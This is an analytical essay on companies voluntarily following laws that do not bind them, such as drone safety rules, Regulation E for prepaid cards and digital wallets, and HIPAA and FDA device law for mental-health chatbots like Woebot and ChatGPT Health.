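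UPS also voluntarily submitted a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding who must deal with them and checking that the solution works. At the time, the FAA required such systems of large airlines but not of Part 135 carriers, and UPS described its programme as a voluntary first for a drone carrier. In 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to Part 135 carriers, including UPS's drone operation. The rule suited drones fairly well because it requires a company to look for its own hazards, whether or not they resemble an airliner's.

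### DJI's geofencing

A company that accepts an exemption is bound by its conditions, but DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, restricted its own products without any such obligation. In 2013 it began using geofencing, in which a drone's software compares its position with a map and keeps the drone out of certain areas, such as the surroundings of a major airport. Users with permission to fly in a restricted area could ask DJI to unlock it.

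On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced its own map in the United States with FAA data and turned its no-fly zones into warnings that an operator can dismiss. The company said that regulators had developed their own rules and tools since 2013, including a requirement that drones broadcast their identity, and that the operator should bear final responsibility. It also noted that the FAA did not require geofencing. DJI had made a similar change in Europe a year earlier.

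Brendan Schulman, who had been Pirker's lawyer and then DJI's head of policy, criticised the decision. He argued that there was substantial evidence that geofencing had made flying safer, especially among people who knew little about airspace.

Individual accidents show the limits of geofencing better than its benefits. Four days before the announcement, a DJI drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and damaged its wing, while geofencing was still in operation. In September 2017, another DJI drone struck an Army helicopter near New York. The NTSB found that the hobbyist flying it relied on DJI's app to tell him about restrictions, but DJI had temporarily disabled the feature that showed short-term ones. A voluntary safeguard can lead people to stop checking for themselves, and losing it is then more dangerous than never having had it.

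The effect of the withdrawal is hard to measure because DJI changed the system nationwide at once, leaving no American control group.

DJI removed the restriction with a software update and needed no regulator's consent. UPS could not have done the same with its drones' geofence, which triggers a parachute if a drone leaves its route, because the FAA's conditions required crews to know how to verify the boundaries before a flight. Still, a voluntary restriction can last a long time. DJI's lasted more than eleven years, whereas the FAA's requirement of a crewed pilot's licence for commercial drones lasted less than two. DJI may also face legal consequences, since someone injured in a former no-fly zone could argue that the company was negligent to remove a safeguard it had shown to be practical.

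### Proposed Part 108

The FAA is trying to replace individual permissions for long-distance flights with a general rule, Part 108. It published a proposal on 7 August 2025, nearly a year after Congress's deadline for doing so. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version had been under review since 10 July 2026 at the White House office that checks major regulations. As of 3 December, the FAA had not issued the final rule, which was due by law on 7 December.

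Much of the proposal resembles what delivery companies already do. It would make the company responsible for training its staff, and would not require the people who supervise flights to hold a pilot's certificate. This extends the reasoning of the 2021 UPS decision, under which UPS's pilots still need the Part 107 certificate. The proposal would also let electronic systems replace human observers in detecting other aircraft, as UPS's radar does. When UPS applied to use the radar, North Carolina's transportation department supported it partly because, it said, the company's work had helped the FAA advance its rulemaking. This is close to legal endogeneity, except that the FAA had approved each practice before it became a model for the rule.

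The proposal would also let manufacturers certify that their own drones meet industry standards accepted by the FAA, instead of going through the longer process for certifying a new type of aircraft.

Drone companies have lobbied for such a rule for years. FLYING Magazine's *2 Rules Under Review Could Reshape U.S. Commercial Drone Operations* explains that it would let them fly beyond the operator's sight without special waivers and expand more easily. DJI, however, opposes a provision that would admit only drones made in the United States or in a country that has a suitable airworthiness agreement with the United States. China has no agreement that would clearly qualify its drones. Like the ownership rule in Part 135, this provision would exclude some companies for reasons other than how safely their drones fly.

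Pilots of crewed aircraft have different objections, mainly to the rules on who must give way. Under Part 107, a drone must yield to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to yield to a Part 108 drone in some circumstances. This would not apply near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. Ryan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would avoid each other.

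The change matters most to pilots who fly low, such as crop dusters. The crop dusters' association had already questioned whether UPS's radar would detect them reliably. A pilot cannot easily give way to a drone that is too small to see. Pilots could regain the right of way by fitting a device that broadcasts the plane's position, but the owners of older aircraft would then be paying to accommodate drones.

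## Payment firms and consumer law written for bank cards

In 2014 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) read hundreds of prepaid card contracts and counted how many promised the protections that the law already gave to people with bank debit cards. It is usually hard to find out how many companies follow a rule that does not bind them. This count shows how firms behave when an older law covers a close substitute for their product but not the product itself.

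### How Regulation E works

Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, when banks were introducing cash machines. Regulation E, which puts the Act into practice, protects customers against theft and mistakes.

The regulation limits how much a customer can lose if a thief uses their debit card, and the CFPB's *Study of prepaid account agreements* (2014) summarises the limits. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card is missing loses at most $50, while one who takes longer can lose up to $500. If the thief spends $200 in those two days and another $300 before the customer calls, the customer bears $50 of the first amount and all of the second, a total of $350. Customers must also report any unauthorised transfer on a statement within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, or they can be liable for later thefts.

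When a customer disputes a payment, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days if it first puts the disputed money back in the account, which is called provisional credit. This credit matters most to customers who need the money for rent or food in the meantime. If the bank cannot show that the customer authorised the payment, it must refund the money.

Regulation E applied to a consumer's account at a financial institution and was written with checking and savings accounts in mind. Someone who buys a prepaid card in a shop often has no such account, and the bank behind the card typically pools all the cardholders' money in one account. The Federal Reserve, which was responsible for the regulation until 2011, extended it to payroll cards in 2006 but left out general purpose reloadable cards, which people buy, add money to and use much like debit cards.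 Consumers loaded less than $1 billion onto these reloadable cards in 2003 and nearly $65 billion in 2012, according to the CFPB's *Prepaid Accounts Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (Regulation E)* (2014).

### What the contracts promised

CFPB staff collected 325 agreements between August 2013 and September 2014. Ninety were for payroll and government benefit cards that Regulation E already covered, and all of these promised full protection against theft and errors. The 207 agreements for general purpose reloadable cards are better evidence of voluntary behaviour.

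| Protection | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on losses from unauthorised use | 181 (87%) | 22 (11%) | 4 (2%) |
| Investigation of errors, with provisional credit | 141 (68%) | 65 (31%) | 1 (0.5%) |

Of the 65 agreements with partial protection against errors, 40 restricted provisional credit and 25 did not offer it. Firms were evidently more reluctant to pay before they knew whether a claim was genuine. The five companies that handled most of the money on these cards gave customers somewhat better protection. All 22 of their agreements fully limited customers' losses, and 17 offered full protection against errors.

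The contracts also suggest that firms had copied the regulation. Under Regulation E, the provider of a payroll card could avoid sending regular statements if, among other things, it gave customers at least 60 days of account history. Of the 153 reloadable-card agreements with a clear policy on how far back the history went, 132 provided 60 days. Companies that had designed their own protections would probably have chosen a wider range of periods.

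The figures probably overstate how closely the contracts matched the regulation, because staff ignored differences in deadlines. For example, some contracts started the customer's deadline for reporting an error on the transaction date, while Regulation E would have started it when the customer looked at the account history. Staff read contracts rather than complaint files, so the study doesn't show how often firms paid refunds.

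### How much choice the firms had

Some of this compliance was a condition of receiving federal payments, such as Social Security benefits or tax refunds. Since 2010 the Treasury had allowed these deposits onto a prepaid card only if the issuer gave the cardholder the same protections as a payroll card.

The Treasury's condition probably explains some of the 40 agreements that restricted provisional credit. The study's example is a contract that gives the credit only to accounts receiving federal payments or wages, which is little more than the company had to do. The companies behind the 141 agreements with full protection extended it to all customers. They may have been generous, or they may just have found one system simpler to run than two.

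Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard also had their own rules freeing cardholders from liability for certain unauthorised transactions, and most of the agreements mentioned these rules. The 87% figure is therefore weaker evidence of voluntary compliance than it looks. The 68% figure is probably a better guide, though the Treasury's condition affects it too.

Green Dot's chief executive, Steve Streit, said in Banking Exchange's *CFPB hits prepaid card accounts hard* that the company, the largest provider of reloadable cards, had for many years "voluntarily provided full checking account style consumer protections". He welcomed the CFPB's decision to make them compulsory because it would end regulatory uncertainty and create a level playing field, with his competitors having to bear the same costs.

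### Making the promises binding

The CFPB proposed to extend Regulation E to prepaid accounts in November 2014 and issued the final rule in October 2016. According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *CFPB Issues Long-Awaited Prepaid Account Products Final Rule* (2016), the CFPB understood that many companies were already substantially complying. The CFPB postponed the rule twice after firms said they would have trouble meeting parts of it. The rule took effect on 1 April 2019.

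The industry mostly accepted the protections it already offered and objected to the rest. The Network Branded Prepaid Card Association (NBPCA, 2015) agreed that customers who registered their cards and had an ongoing relationship with the provider should have limited liability and a way to correct errors, but it opposed applying the rule to so many kinds of card. After the CFPB issued the rule, the association's president complained that companies would have to give customers several similar but not identical fee disclosures.

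Existing contracts directly influenced one provision, on unregistered reloadable cards. Someone who buys such a card in a shop can often spend the money on it before giving the company a name or address. In 2014 the CFPB proposed to exempt these cards from the protections against theft and errors until the customer registered and the company verified their identity. The protections would then also have applied to earlier transactions.

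The CFPB changed its mind after studying the 325 contracts and reading public comments. Most contracts appeared to offer the protections, and very few treated unregistered cards differently. The 2016 rule therefore required companies to investigate errors and limit losses on unregistered cards too, but not to give provisional credit. The CFPB believed this generally reflected existing industry practice.

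Companies then objected to being held to it, for reasons recorded in the CFPB's *Rules Concerning Prepaid Accounts Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (2018). To check a disputed online purchase, a company may compare the delivery address with the one it has on file, but it has no address for an unregistered customer. Some customers deny purchases they made, and since the law puts the burden of proof on the company, it would often have to pay.

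The CFPB withdrew the requirement in 2018, before it had taken effect. It went further than its original proposal by no longer requiring companies to cover transactions made before a customer registered. Firms may not have noticed how much their contracts promised. They may also have been comfortable with a promise they could interpret themselves, but not with a duty a regulator could enforce.

This was an unusually visible case of legal endogeneity because the regulator used firms' contracts as evidence of what it could reasonably require. It also shows that the process can be reversed, at least while an industry is still preparing for a rule and can persuade the agency that its earlier practice is a poor guide. The CFPB did keep companies' promises legally binding in one situation. If a card programme has no process for verifying its customers, the company must disclose what protections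 it offers, if any, and then follow the process it disclosed.

The CFPB also had to adapt parts of Regulation E that assumed the customer had a bank account. Under the old regulation, a bank that sends someone a card they did not ask for must explain how to dispose of it if they don't want it. That makes sense when the customer can get the money another way. But some prisons put a released prisoner's money on a prepaid card, and someone who throws away the card could lose the money. Companies feared that the rule would force them to offer a cheque as an alternative. The CFPB told them instead to warn recipients that there was initially no other way to receive the money, and to explain what would happen if they disposed of the card.

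### What earlier compliance saved

The CFPB estimated how many hours of paperwork the prepaid rule would require when companies first adopted it. The figures below, from the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfer Act (Regulation E) 12 CFR 1005*, cover only its share of those hours. It attributed half of the hours for nonbank companies to the Federal Trade Commission.

| Requirement | One-time hours | Share of total |
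|---|---|---|
| Short fee disclosure | 42,273 | 55% |
| Access to account information | 25,356 | 33% |
| Long fee disclosure | 8,455 | 11% |
| Error resolution and limits on losses | 164 | 0.2% |
| Sending agreements to the CFPB | 98 | 0.1% |

The CFPB expected only 20 companies to need to change their procedures for errors and losses, compared with 160 that would need to prepare the short fee disclosure. *Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection* (2016), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, also explains that most prepaid programmes already followed Regulation E as it applied to payroll cards, so the one-time work on errors fell to the relatively few that did not.

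Voluntary compliance explains only part of the difference between 164 hours and 42,273. The CFPB assumed that a company would need eight hours to fix its error procedures for each deficient programme, but 40 hours to prepare a short disclosure for each schedule of fees. If all 160 companies had needed as much work on errors as the 20 did, the total would have been about 1,300 hours, so by this measure earlier compliance saved only about 1,200 hours. The true saving may have been larger, since a company with no procedures would have needed more than eight hours.

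The estimate also leaves out refunds and fraud losses, the costs companies worried about in the dispute over unregistered cards. A firm that had complied for years was already paying these costs, so making the protection compulsory added little to its expenses.

We can't infer much from these savings about a developer that follows an old safety standard for a physical product. A card company can adopt most of Regulation E by changing its contracts and training its staff, but a carmaker may have to redesign the vehicle, so we should not expect 68% of robot makers to follow a standard that does not cover them. Physical products can also cause deaths, which no payment can undo, whereas a refund can undo most of the harm from a stolen card. The prepaid case is more useful as evidence about regulators. The CFPB used what firms were already doing to decide what the law should require, and a safety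 agency could do the same.

Even for payments, the evidence on customers' welfare is limited. The CFPB counted promises before the rule and estimated hours of work afterwards. To judge whether the rule helped, researchers would need to know how much money customers lost to theft and errors before and after April 2019, and how many cards the companies withdrew because of the extra cost.

### PayPal and the prepaid-card form

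The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that the prepaid rule also covers digital wallets that can hold money, but not those that only store the details of the user's bank cards. PayPal's wallet can hold a balance, so the company had to comply. It sued the CFPB in December 2019.

PayPal challenged two provisions. One required companies to show new customers the short disclosure, a standard form listing the seven most common fees. The other made customers wait 30 days before they could link certain kinds of credit to a prepaid account.

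PayPal argued that the rule fitted its product badly. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2023), a law-firm publication, PayPal said the rule forced it to make misleading and inapplicable disclosures and prevented it from adding clarifying information. Stempel, a journalist who covered the case, reports PayPal's further argument that a prepaid card's small size arguably justifies a rigid form, but a wallet on a phone or website has more room to explain its fees. The 30-day wait could also interfere with a basic function of a digital wallet, letting people pay with credit cards they already have.

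The CFPB based its rule on what a product can do. If a wallet can hold money and pay many shops, its owner can use it like a prepaid card and needs similar protection. This is a strong argument for covering theft and errors, since a thief can empty either kind of account. It is a weaker argument for requiring the fee form, because products with similar uses can have different fees. The CFPB had already accepted that the credit rules caused difficulties for wallets. Its 2018 amendments made an exception for certain arrangements between wallet companies and issuers of ordinary credit cards, which had to follow credit-card law anyway.

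The courts took more than four years to consider whether the provisions fit payment firms. On 30 December 2020, the district court struck down both provisions, ruling that the CFPB had exceeded its authority (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2021). The CFPB appealed on the fee form but not on the 30-day wait, so the wait provision lost its effect, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

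Congress had told the CFPB to write model clauses that companies could choose to use, and PayPal argued that the fee form amounted to a compulsory one. In February 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument because companies could use wording "substantially similar" to the CFPB's. The court sent the case back to the district court to consider PayPal's other arguments, and warned that the CFPB could not necessarily impose any content and format it liked.

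In March 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered in *PayPal, Inc. v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2024) whether applying the form to digital wallets was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision that lacks a reasonable justification. PayPal argued that the CFPB had no rational basis for subjecting wallets to this level of scrutiny (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2024). The court ruled for PayPal and set aside the requirement for wallets.

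The CFPB appealed again, but on 21 April 2025 it agreed with PayPal to end the case. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Agrees to Halt Appeal of PayPal Win on Digital Wallet Rule* (2025) describes this as part of the agency's wider retreat, under acting director Russell Vought, from defending its rules. Dropping the appeal is therefore weak evidence that the CFPB came to agree with PayPal about the form. No appeals court has ruled on whether the form suits a digital wallet.

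PayPal challenged only some of the Regulation E provisions that applied to wallets. It did not challenge the limits on losses or the duty to investigate errors, so those rules still applied to wallets that hold money after more than five years of litigation. Both rules address a risk that these wallets share with bank cards.

### Buy-now-pay-later loans

Buy-now-pay-later lenders let shoppers pay for a purchase in instalments, often four payments over six weeks with no interest. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 and its implementing rule, Regulation Z, mostly cover loans with a finance charge or more than four instalments, and the typical buy-now-pay-later loan has neither.

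In May 2024 the CFPB issued *Use of Digital User Accounts to Access Buy Now, Pay Later Loans*, an interpretive rule (a form of guidance on existing law) that covered these lenders on a different legal basis. Some credit-card duties in Regulation Z apply to a card issuer even if it charges no interest. The CFPB concluded that the online account a shopper uses to take out a buy now, pay later loan is a "credit card", which makes the lender a card issuer.

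According to Payments Dive, a trade news site, the main protections would require lenders to investigate disputes, refund customers for returned products, limit customers' liability for unauthorised use and send billing statements. Most of these suit instalment loans well. A shopper who returns a coat should not have to keep paying for it, whether they bought it with a credit card or an instalment loan.

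The rules on billing statements fit buy-now-pay-later loans less well. Credit-card law was written for open-end credit, which a customer can repay and borrow again for years. A buy-now-pay-later loan is usually closed-end, with a fixed amount and repayment schedule. If payments are due every two weeks, some come due before a monthly statement would arrive.

The interpretive rule took effect on 30 July 2024, and the Financial Technology Association, an industry group, challenged it in court. After the change of administration, the CFPB told the court on 26 March 2025 that it planned to revoke the rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Consumer Finance Monitor (2025) reports that the judge paused the lawsuit in April. The CFPB then announced that it would not prioritize enforcing the rule (statement reproduced in PYMNTS's *Pay Later Economy Gets Regulatory Reprieve as CFPB Moves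 to Rescind BNPL*) and formally withdrew the rule on 12 May. In June it said that it would not issue a revised version. Consumer Finance Monitor (2025) reports that the agency now believed it had wrongly applied open-end rules to closed-end loans, at substantial cost to lenders and with little benefit to consumers.

Nobody seems to have surveyed buy-now-pay-later contracts as the 2014 study did prepaid ones, so it is hard to say how many lenders offered refunds, investigated disputes or limited customers' liability before the rule, or how many stopped after the CFPB withdrew it. Lenders had commercial reasons to deal with returns anyway, because shops and repeat customers expect it, but they had less reason to send card-style statements. A researcher could test this by comparing archived contracts from before May 2024, the nine months when the rule was in effect, and the period after its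 withdrawal.

The withdrawal changed the CFPB's interpretation but did not amend the Truth in Lending Act or Regulation Z. A customer could still argue in court that a buy-now-pay-later account is a credit card, although the agency's new position would help the lender's defence. A lender that still follows the credit-card rules is again complying with a law that may not apply to it.

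## Health chatbots, medical privacy law and medical device law

A psychologist in the United States must usually keep patients' records private under federal law, but the maker of a mental-health chatbot often has no such duty. The company can choose to follow the law anyway, as prepaid card companies once could with Regulation E. It also has some control over whether its chatbot counts as a medical device, because that depends largely on what the company says the chatbot is for.

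### Whom the privacy law covers

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to health-care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. The Department of Health and Human Services can investigate and penalise violations, but HIPAA does not cover a consumer AI tool when people share their own health information with it (MedCity News, 2026).

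The protection therefore depends on who holds the information. A blood test result is protected in a hospital's files, but the copy a patient uploads to a chatbot is not. In Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that the United States has no general privacy law, so each company sets its own rules for such data.

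### When a chatbot is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk devices. The table is based on the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its outside advisers.

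| Purpose of the app | Legal status | FDA review before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging exercise and good sleep, without reference to a disease | Not a device | None |
| Giving people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" for anxious moments | Low-risk device | None, because the FDA does not enforce the requirement |
| Treating major depression | Device | Required |

Companies sell most mental-health apps as general wellness products, which the FDA does not review. The same conversation about sleeplessness could belong in any row of the table, depending on its purpose. The FDA can infer that purpose from an app's design and distribution as well as from the company's statements, so a disclaimer alone does not establish it.

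The FDA typically expects a randomised trial for a treatment. Many people in mental-health studies improve on a placebo, so the control group should get a sham app that resembles the real one but lacks the therapy. The company must normally also keep procedures for designing the product and correcting faults, known as a quality system, and report certain injuries after the product goes on sale.

### How Woebot followed both laws

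Woebot was a chatbot for people with symptoms of anxiety and depression. It used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. Unlike ChatGPT, which composes its replies, Woebot interpreted each message and chose a suitable reply from those that writers had prepared under clinical supervision.

Woebot Health, which made the Woebot chatbot, told users that it treated all their data as protected health information and met every HIPAA requirement, "even when the data is not legally classified as such". An outside firm audited the company's controls and reported no exceptions. The company also promised never to sell user data or share it for advertising.

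The company extended these protections to people HIPAA did not cover, which fear of HIPAA penalties can't explain. But it also supplied Woebot to health systems, and HIPAA would normally bind a contractor that handles their patients' data. One set of procedures for everyone may have been simpler than two, as it may have been for the card companies that received federal payments. Compliance was also good advertising, and the company listed "HIPAA compliant" first among its safety credentials.

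Woebot Health also prepared for medical device law. According to *Making behavioral health radically accessible*, the Digital Medicine Society's case study of the company, Woebot Health kept a quality system certified to ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device makers. But the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved any of the three versions of Woebot the company offered.

The company had a good reason to build the system early, because it hoped to sell products that did need FDA authorisation. In 2021 the FDA gave its Breakthrough Device designation to WB001, an eight-week programme for postpartum depression. The designation allows closer contact with the FDA during development, but does not permit sale of the product.

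### What the trials could show

By the time of the case study, Woebot Health had run 16 clinical trials with more than 1,800 participants, averaging a little over 110 per trial. About 1.5 million people had used the chatbot, for an average of 49 minutes each. The case study does not report how much participants' symptoms improved. It cites research in which users formed a bond with Woebot comparable to that between patients and human therapists, but people can feel close to a chatbot without benefiting much from it.

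The trials were also too small to rule out rare harms. Even if all 1,800 participants had used Woebot and none had come to serious harm, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible risk at about 3 in 1,800, or 1 in 600. At that rate, about 2,500 of the 1.5 million users would have been seriously harmed. This figure is an upper limit, and there is no evidence that harm on this scale occurred.

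The most serious risk was that someone in a suicidal crisis might rely on the chatbot. Woebot could detect worrying language and offer information about outside help, but the company warned that it was not a crisis service and that nobody on its staff reviewed such messages in real time. HIPAA protects the confidentiality of a suicidal message but does not require anyone to respond to it. Device law addresses this risk better because the FDA can ask for evidence of how a product handles a crisis before the product reaches users.

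### Why Woebot closed

In April 2025 Woebot Health told users that it would retire its therapy chatbot on 30 June. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation, as Aguilar reported in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025), a newsletter from the health news site STAT. Meeting them was already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI. Adding it was harder still because the FDA had issued no guidance on how to test products based on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT. Darcy believes AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it, according to the summary of STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025).

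Darcy then kept a team of nine to build something new outside the FDA's jurisdiction, which supports her account because it suggests that the company had not simply run out of money.

However, Woebot had operated since 2017 without FDA authorisation. This limited what the company could sell and claim, but doesn't by itself explain why it had to withdraw the existing app. Darcy also has the same reason to blame a regulator as GM did when it abandoned the Origin.

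One commercial explanation is that Woebot earned too little to justify the cost of authorisation. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) lists investments that add up to $107.5 million, so the company could probably have afforded a large trial at some point. Its customers included Akron Children's, an Ohio health-care system that was still within its three-year partnership, signed in 2023, when the app closed. But neither fact shows whether customers paid enough to support the business.

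Other companies did get FDA authorisation for scripted products. *FDA Perspective* (Scott, 2025) lists nine digital therapies, including MamaLift Plus for postpartum depression, the condition WB001 was meant to treat. A product without generative AI could therefore meet the FDA's requirements. Authorisation did not guarantee revenue, though. Pear Therapeutics, which had developed three of the nine products, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023.

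Competition from general-purpose chatbots is another plausible explanation. Therapy and companionship ranked first in Harvard Business Review's 2025 list of uses of generative AI, according to the law firm Steptoe. A company offering scripted replies would have had trouble competing with free products that could discuss anything, and adding an LLM would have created the problem Darcy described.

These explanations are compatible. The cost of FDA authorisation matters more to a company whose product earns little, and the lack of guidance on LLMs matters more when users expect an LLM. Judging how much each explanation matters would require Woebot Health's revenue, the number of people using the app in its last year and the cost of the trials the FDA wanted, none of which is public.

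### What the FDA has done since

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none for mental health. It had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental-health devices, all without AI.

*FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes the committee's recommendations on a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. They covered the evidence needed before sale, monitoring afterwards, labelling and how clinicians should use such a product.

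The FDA's presentation to the committee shows how unsettled the requirements were. Scott listed three hazards: a chatbot might miss a crisis, overlook a physical illness that looks like a mental one, or give bad therapeutic guidance. For a missed crisis, she suggested an escalation plan or automatic emergency detection. For the other two hazards, she put a question mark in place of a safeguard.

A company may also keep updating an LLM after the FDA has reviewed it. In its briefing, the FDA discussed change control plans, in which a company describes future modifications in advance and does not need a new application for each one. These plans partly address the mismatch between old product law and software that changes. They work less well if another company controls the underlying model, since the device maker may not know what will change.

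The FDA returned to the subject on 18 August 2026 with the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions for the public in the FDA's paper. One idea in it, quoted by the regulatory affairs organisation RAPS, is to test a device's competence in a way inspired by "how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". For a chatbot that can discuss almost anything, this might work better than a trial for one diagnosis.

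The FDA also asked about letting the developer of a general-purpose model file information about it for use in reviews of devices built on that model. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise any medical use, and each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. The arrangement could spare a small company from documenting a model it did not build, but the company would still have to pay for any clinical trial.

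Neither the meeting nor the paper changed the law. The FDA stated that the paper was neither draft nor final guidance and did not propose any policy change. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. A company in Woebot Health's position would still lack settled instructions for testing an LLM therapist.

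A company can, however, design a product to fit an existing category. Steptoe describes a diabetes app from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. An LLM talks to the patient, but a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor. The FDA could therefore put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. A developer can't easily split a therapy chatbot this way, because the treatment is delivered through the conversation.

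Fortune (2025) reported that some states had begun to regulate AI therapy apps on their own. Developers, policymakers and mental-health advocates told the magazine that the resulting patchwork of rules did not do enough to protect users.

### ChatGPT Health's narrower claims

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate section of ChatGPT that people could connect to their medical records and fitness apps. It stated that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", which helps keep the product outside the definition of a medical device. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI did not describe it as HIPAA compliant.

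OpenAI made its own privacy promises instead. In January 2026 it said it would not train its foundation models on conversations in the health section. On 23 July it extended the service to US users generally, under the name Health in ChatGPT, and let them use their connected records in ordinary chats. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised not to train on conversations that used those records, regardless of the user's model-training setting.

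That promise lasted less than four months. In the version of its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) dated 19 November, OpenAI still ruled out training its foundation models on the connected records themselves, but said it might use conversations that refer to those records to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. If a user asks about a test result in their records, OpenAI may now train on that conversation unless the user has turned the setting off.

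Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center had warned in January that OpenAI was bound only by its own promises and could change its terms at any time (EPIC, *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, 2026). Woebot Health could also have stopped following HIPAA, but it could not have changed what HIPAA required.

States have begun to pass consumer health data laws, which are written for health data outside the medical system and so fit a consumer chatbot more closely than HIPAA does. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that Washington's and Nevada's laws may cover some of the information people give it.

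| | Woebot | Health in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Company applied it to all users | Company does not claim to follow it |
| Stated medical role | Possible addition to clinical care | Support for medical care, not diagnosis or treatment |
| Replies | Written in advance | Generated by an LLM |
| Testing described by the company | 16 clinical trials | Physicians' assessments of the model's answers |
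| FDA authorisation | None | None |

More than 260 physicians assessed answers from OpenAI's models over 600,000 times, and the company tests new models on realistic health scenarios that physicians helped to write. This testing can show whether a model recommends urgent care when it should, but not whether people follow the advice or get better, which a clinical trial could measure.

### How BetterHelp's HIPAA seal created liability

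OpenAI also avoids a legal risk by not claiming HIPAA compliance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, including by falsely claiming to follow a law that doesn't bind them. The FTC's main precedent in this area concerns BetterHelp, an online service that connects customers with human therapists.

BetterHelp displayed HIPAA seals on its websites from September 2013 to December 2020, and its customer service staff told people it was "HIPAA certified". The FTC alleged in its complaint that no government agency or other outside party had reviewed the company's practices and found they met HIPAA's requirements. HIPAA did not cover hundreds of BetterHelp's therapists, and the company did not know which ones. It removed the seals after the FTC demanded information in an investigation.

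The FTC also alleged that BetterHelp had given customers' health information to advertising platforms after promising to keep it private. In 2017 and 2018, BetterHelp uploaded more than 7 million people's email addresses to Facebook, which matched over 4 million of them to user accounts and so learned that those users had sought therapy.

BetterHelp settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's order, finalised in July 2023, required the company to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds, about 1% of its 2021 revenue, and banned it from sharing health data for advertising. The payment covered all eight counts in the complaint, so we can't tell how much of it was due to the seal.

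In the count about the seal, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp had misled people by implying that someone had checked its compliance with HIPAA. The count did not depend on whether the company had violated HIPAA, or even on whether HIPAA applied. Advertising voluntary compliance makes it partly enforceable, while a company that follows HIPAA without advertising it runs little risk of such a charge.

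Woebot Health was in a much stronger position than BetterHelp because it had an outside audit to support its claim. But by promising to meet every HIPAA requirement for every user, it gave the FTC many things to check. OpenAI has made fewer and narrower promises. The law against deception therefore gives a cautious company a reason to say little about its standards, which leaves customers less informed.

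OpenAI is still bound by its own public statements. A company can generally change its privacy terms for the future if it tells users, but the FTC might object if it applied looser terms to information collected under a stricter promise. OpenAI's November notice does not specify how the company treats conversations held under the July promise.

### Was the stricter company safer?

Woebot Health gave its users stronger formal privacy protections than OpenAI gives people who connect their records to ChatGPT. The two companies have no comparable figures on harm from leaks or misuse of data, so it is harder to show that fewer Woebot users were harmed.

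Woebot's scripts probably made its conversations safer in one respect. A chatbot that can only choose from replies written by experts cannot invent dangerous advice, though it can misread a message and choose the wrong reply. Neither HIPAA nor the quality standard required this design. An LLM, however, can respond to unusual problems that nobody has scripted a reply for, so it might help some people whom Woebot would have failed. Nobody appears to have compared rates of serious harm among users of the two kinds of chatbot.

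It is also unclear whether Woebot's users turned to a general-purpose chatbot, another wellness app such as Earkick, a human therapist or nothing at all. Even if all of them had switched to ChatGPT, OpenAI's figures would barely show it. The number of people asking ChatGPT health questions each week rose from 230 million in January 2026 to 300 million in July, an increase more than 40 times the total number of people who had ever used Woebot.

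A survey of users before the closure could have answered the question. Woebot Health had pledged to anonymise all account data after 31 July 2025, which was good for users' privacy but made it much harder for researchers to contact them for a later survey.

There is better evidence about what the developers did next. Darcy's team had years of experience with clinical trials and a medical-device quality system, and it chose to build its next product where the FDA would not require either. If that product is another wellness app, the burden of complying with device law will have moved an unusually careful team into a less regulated part of the market.

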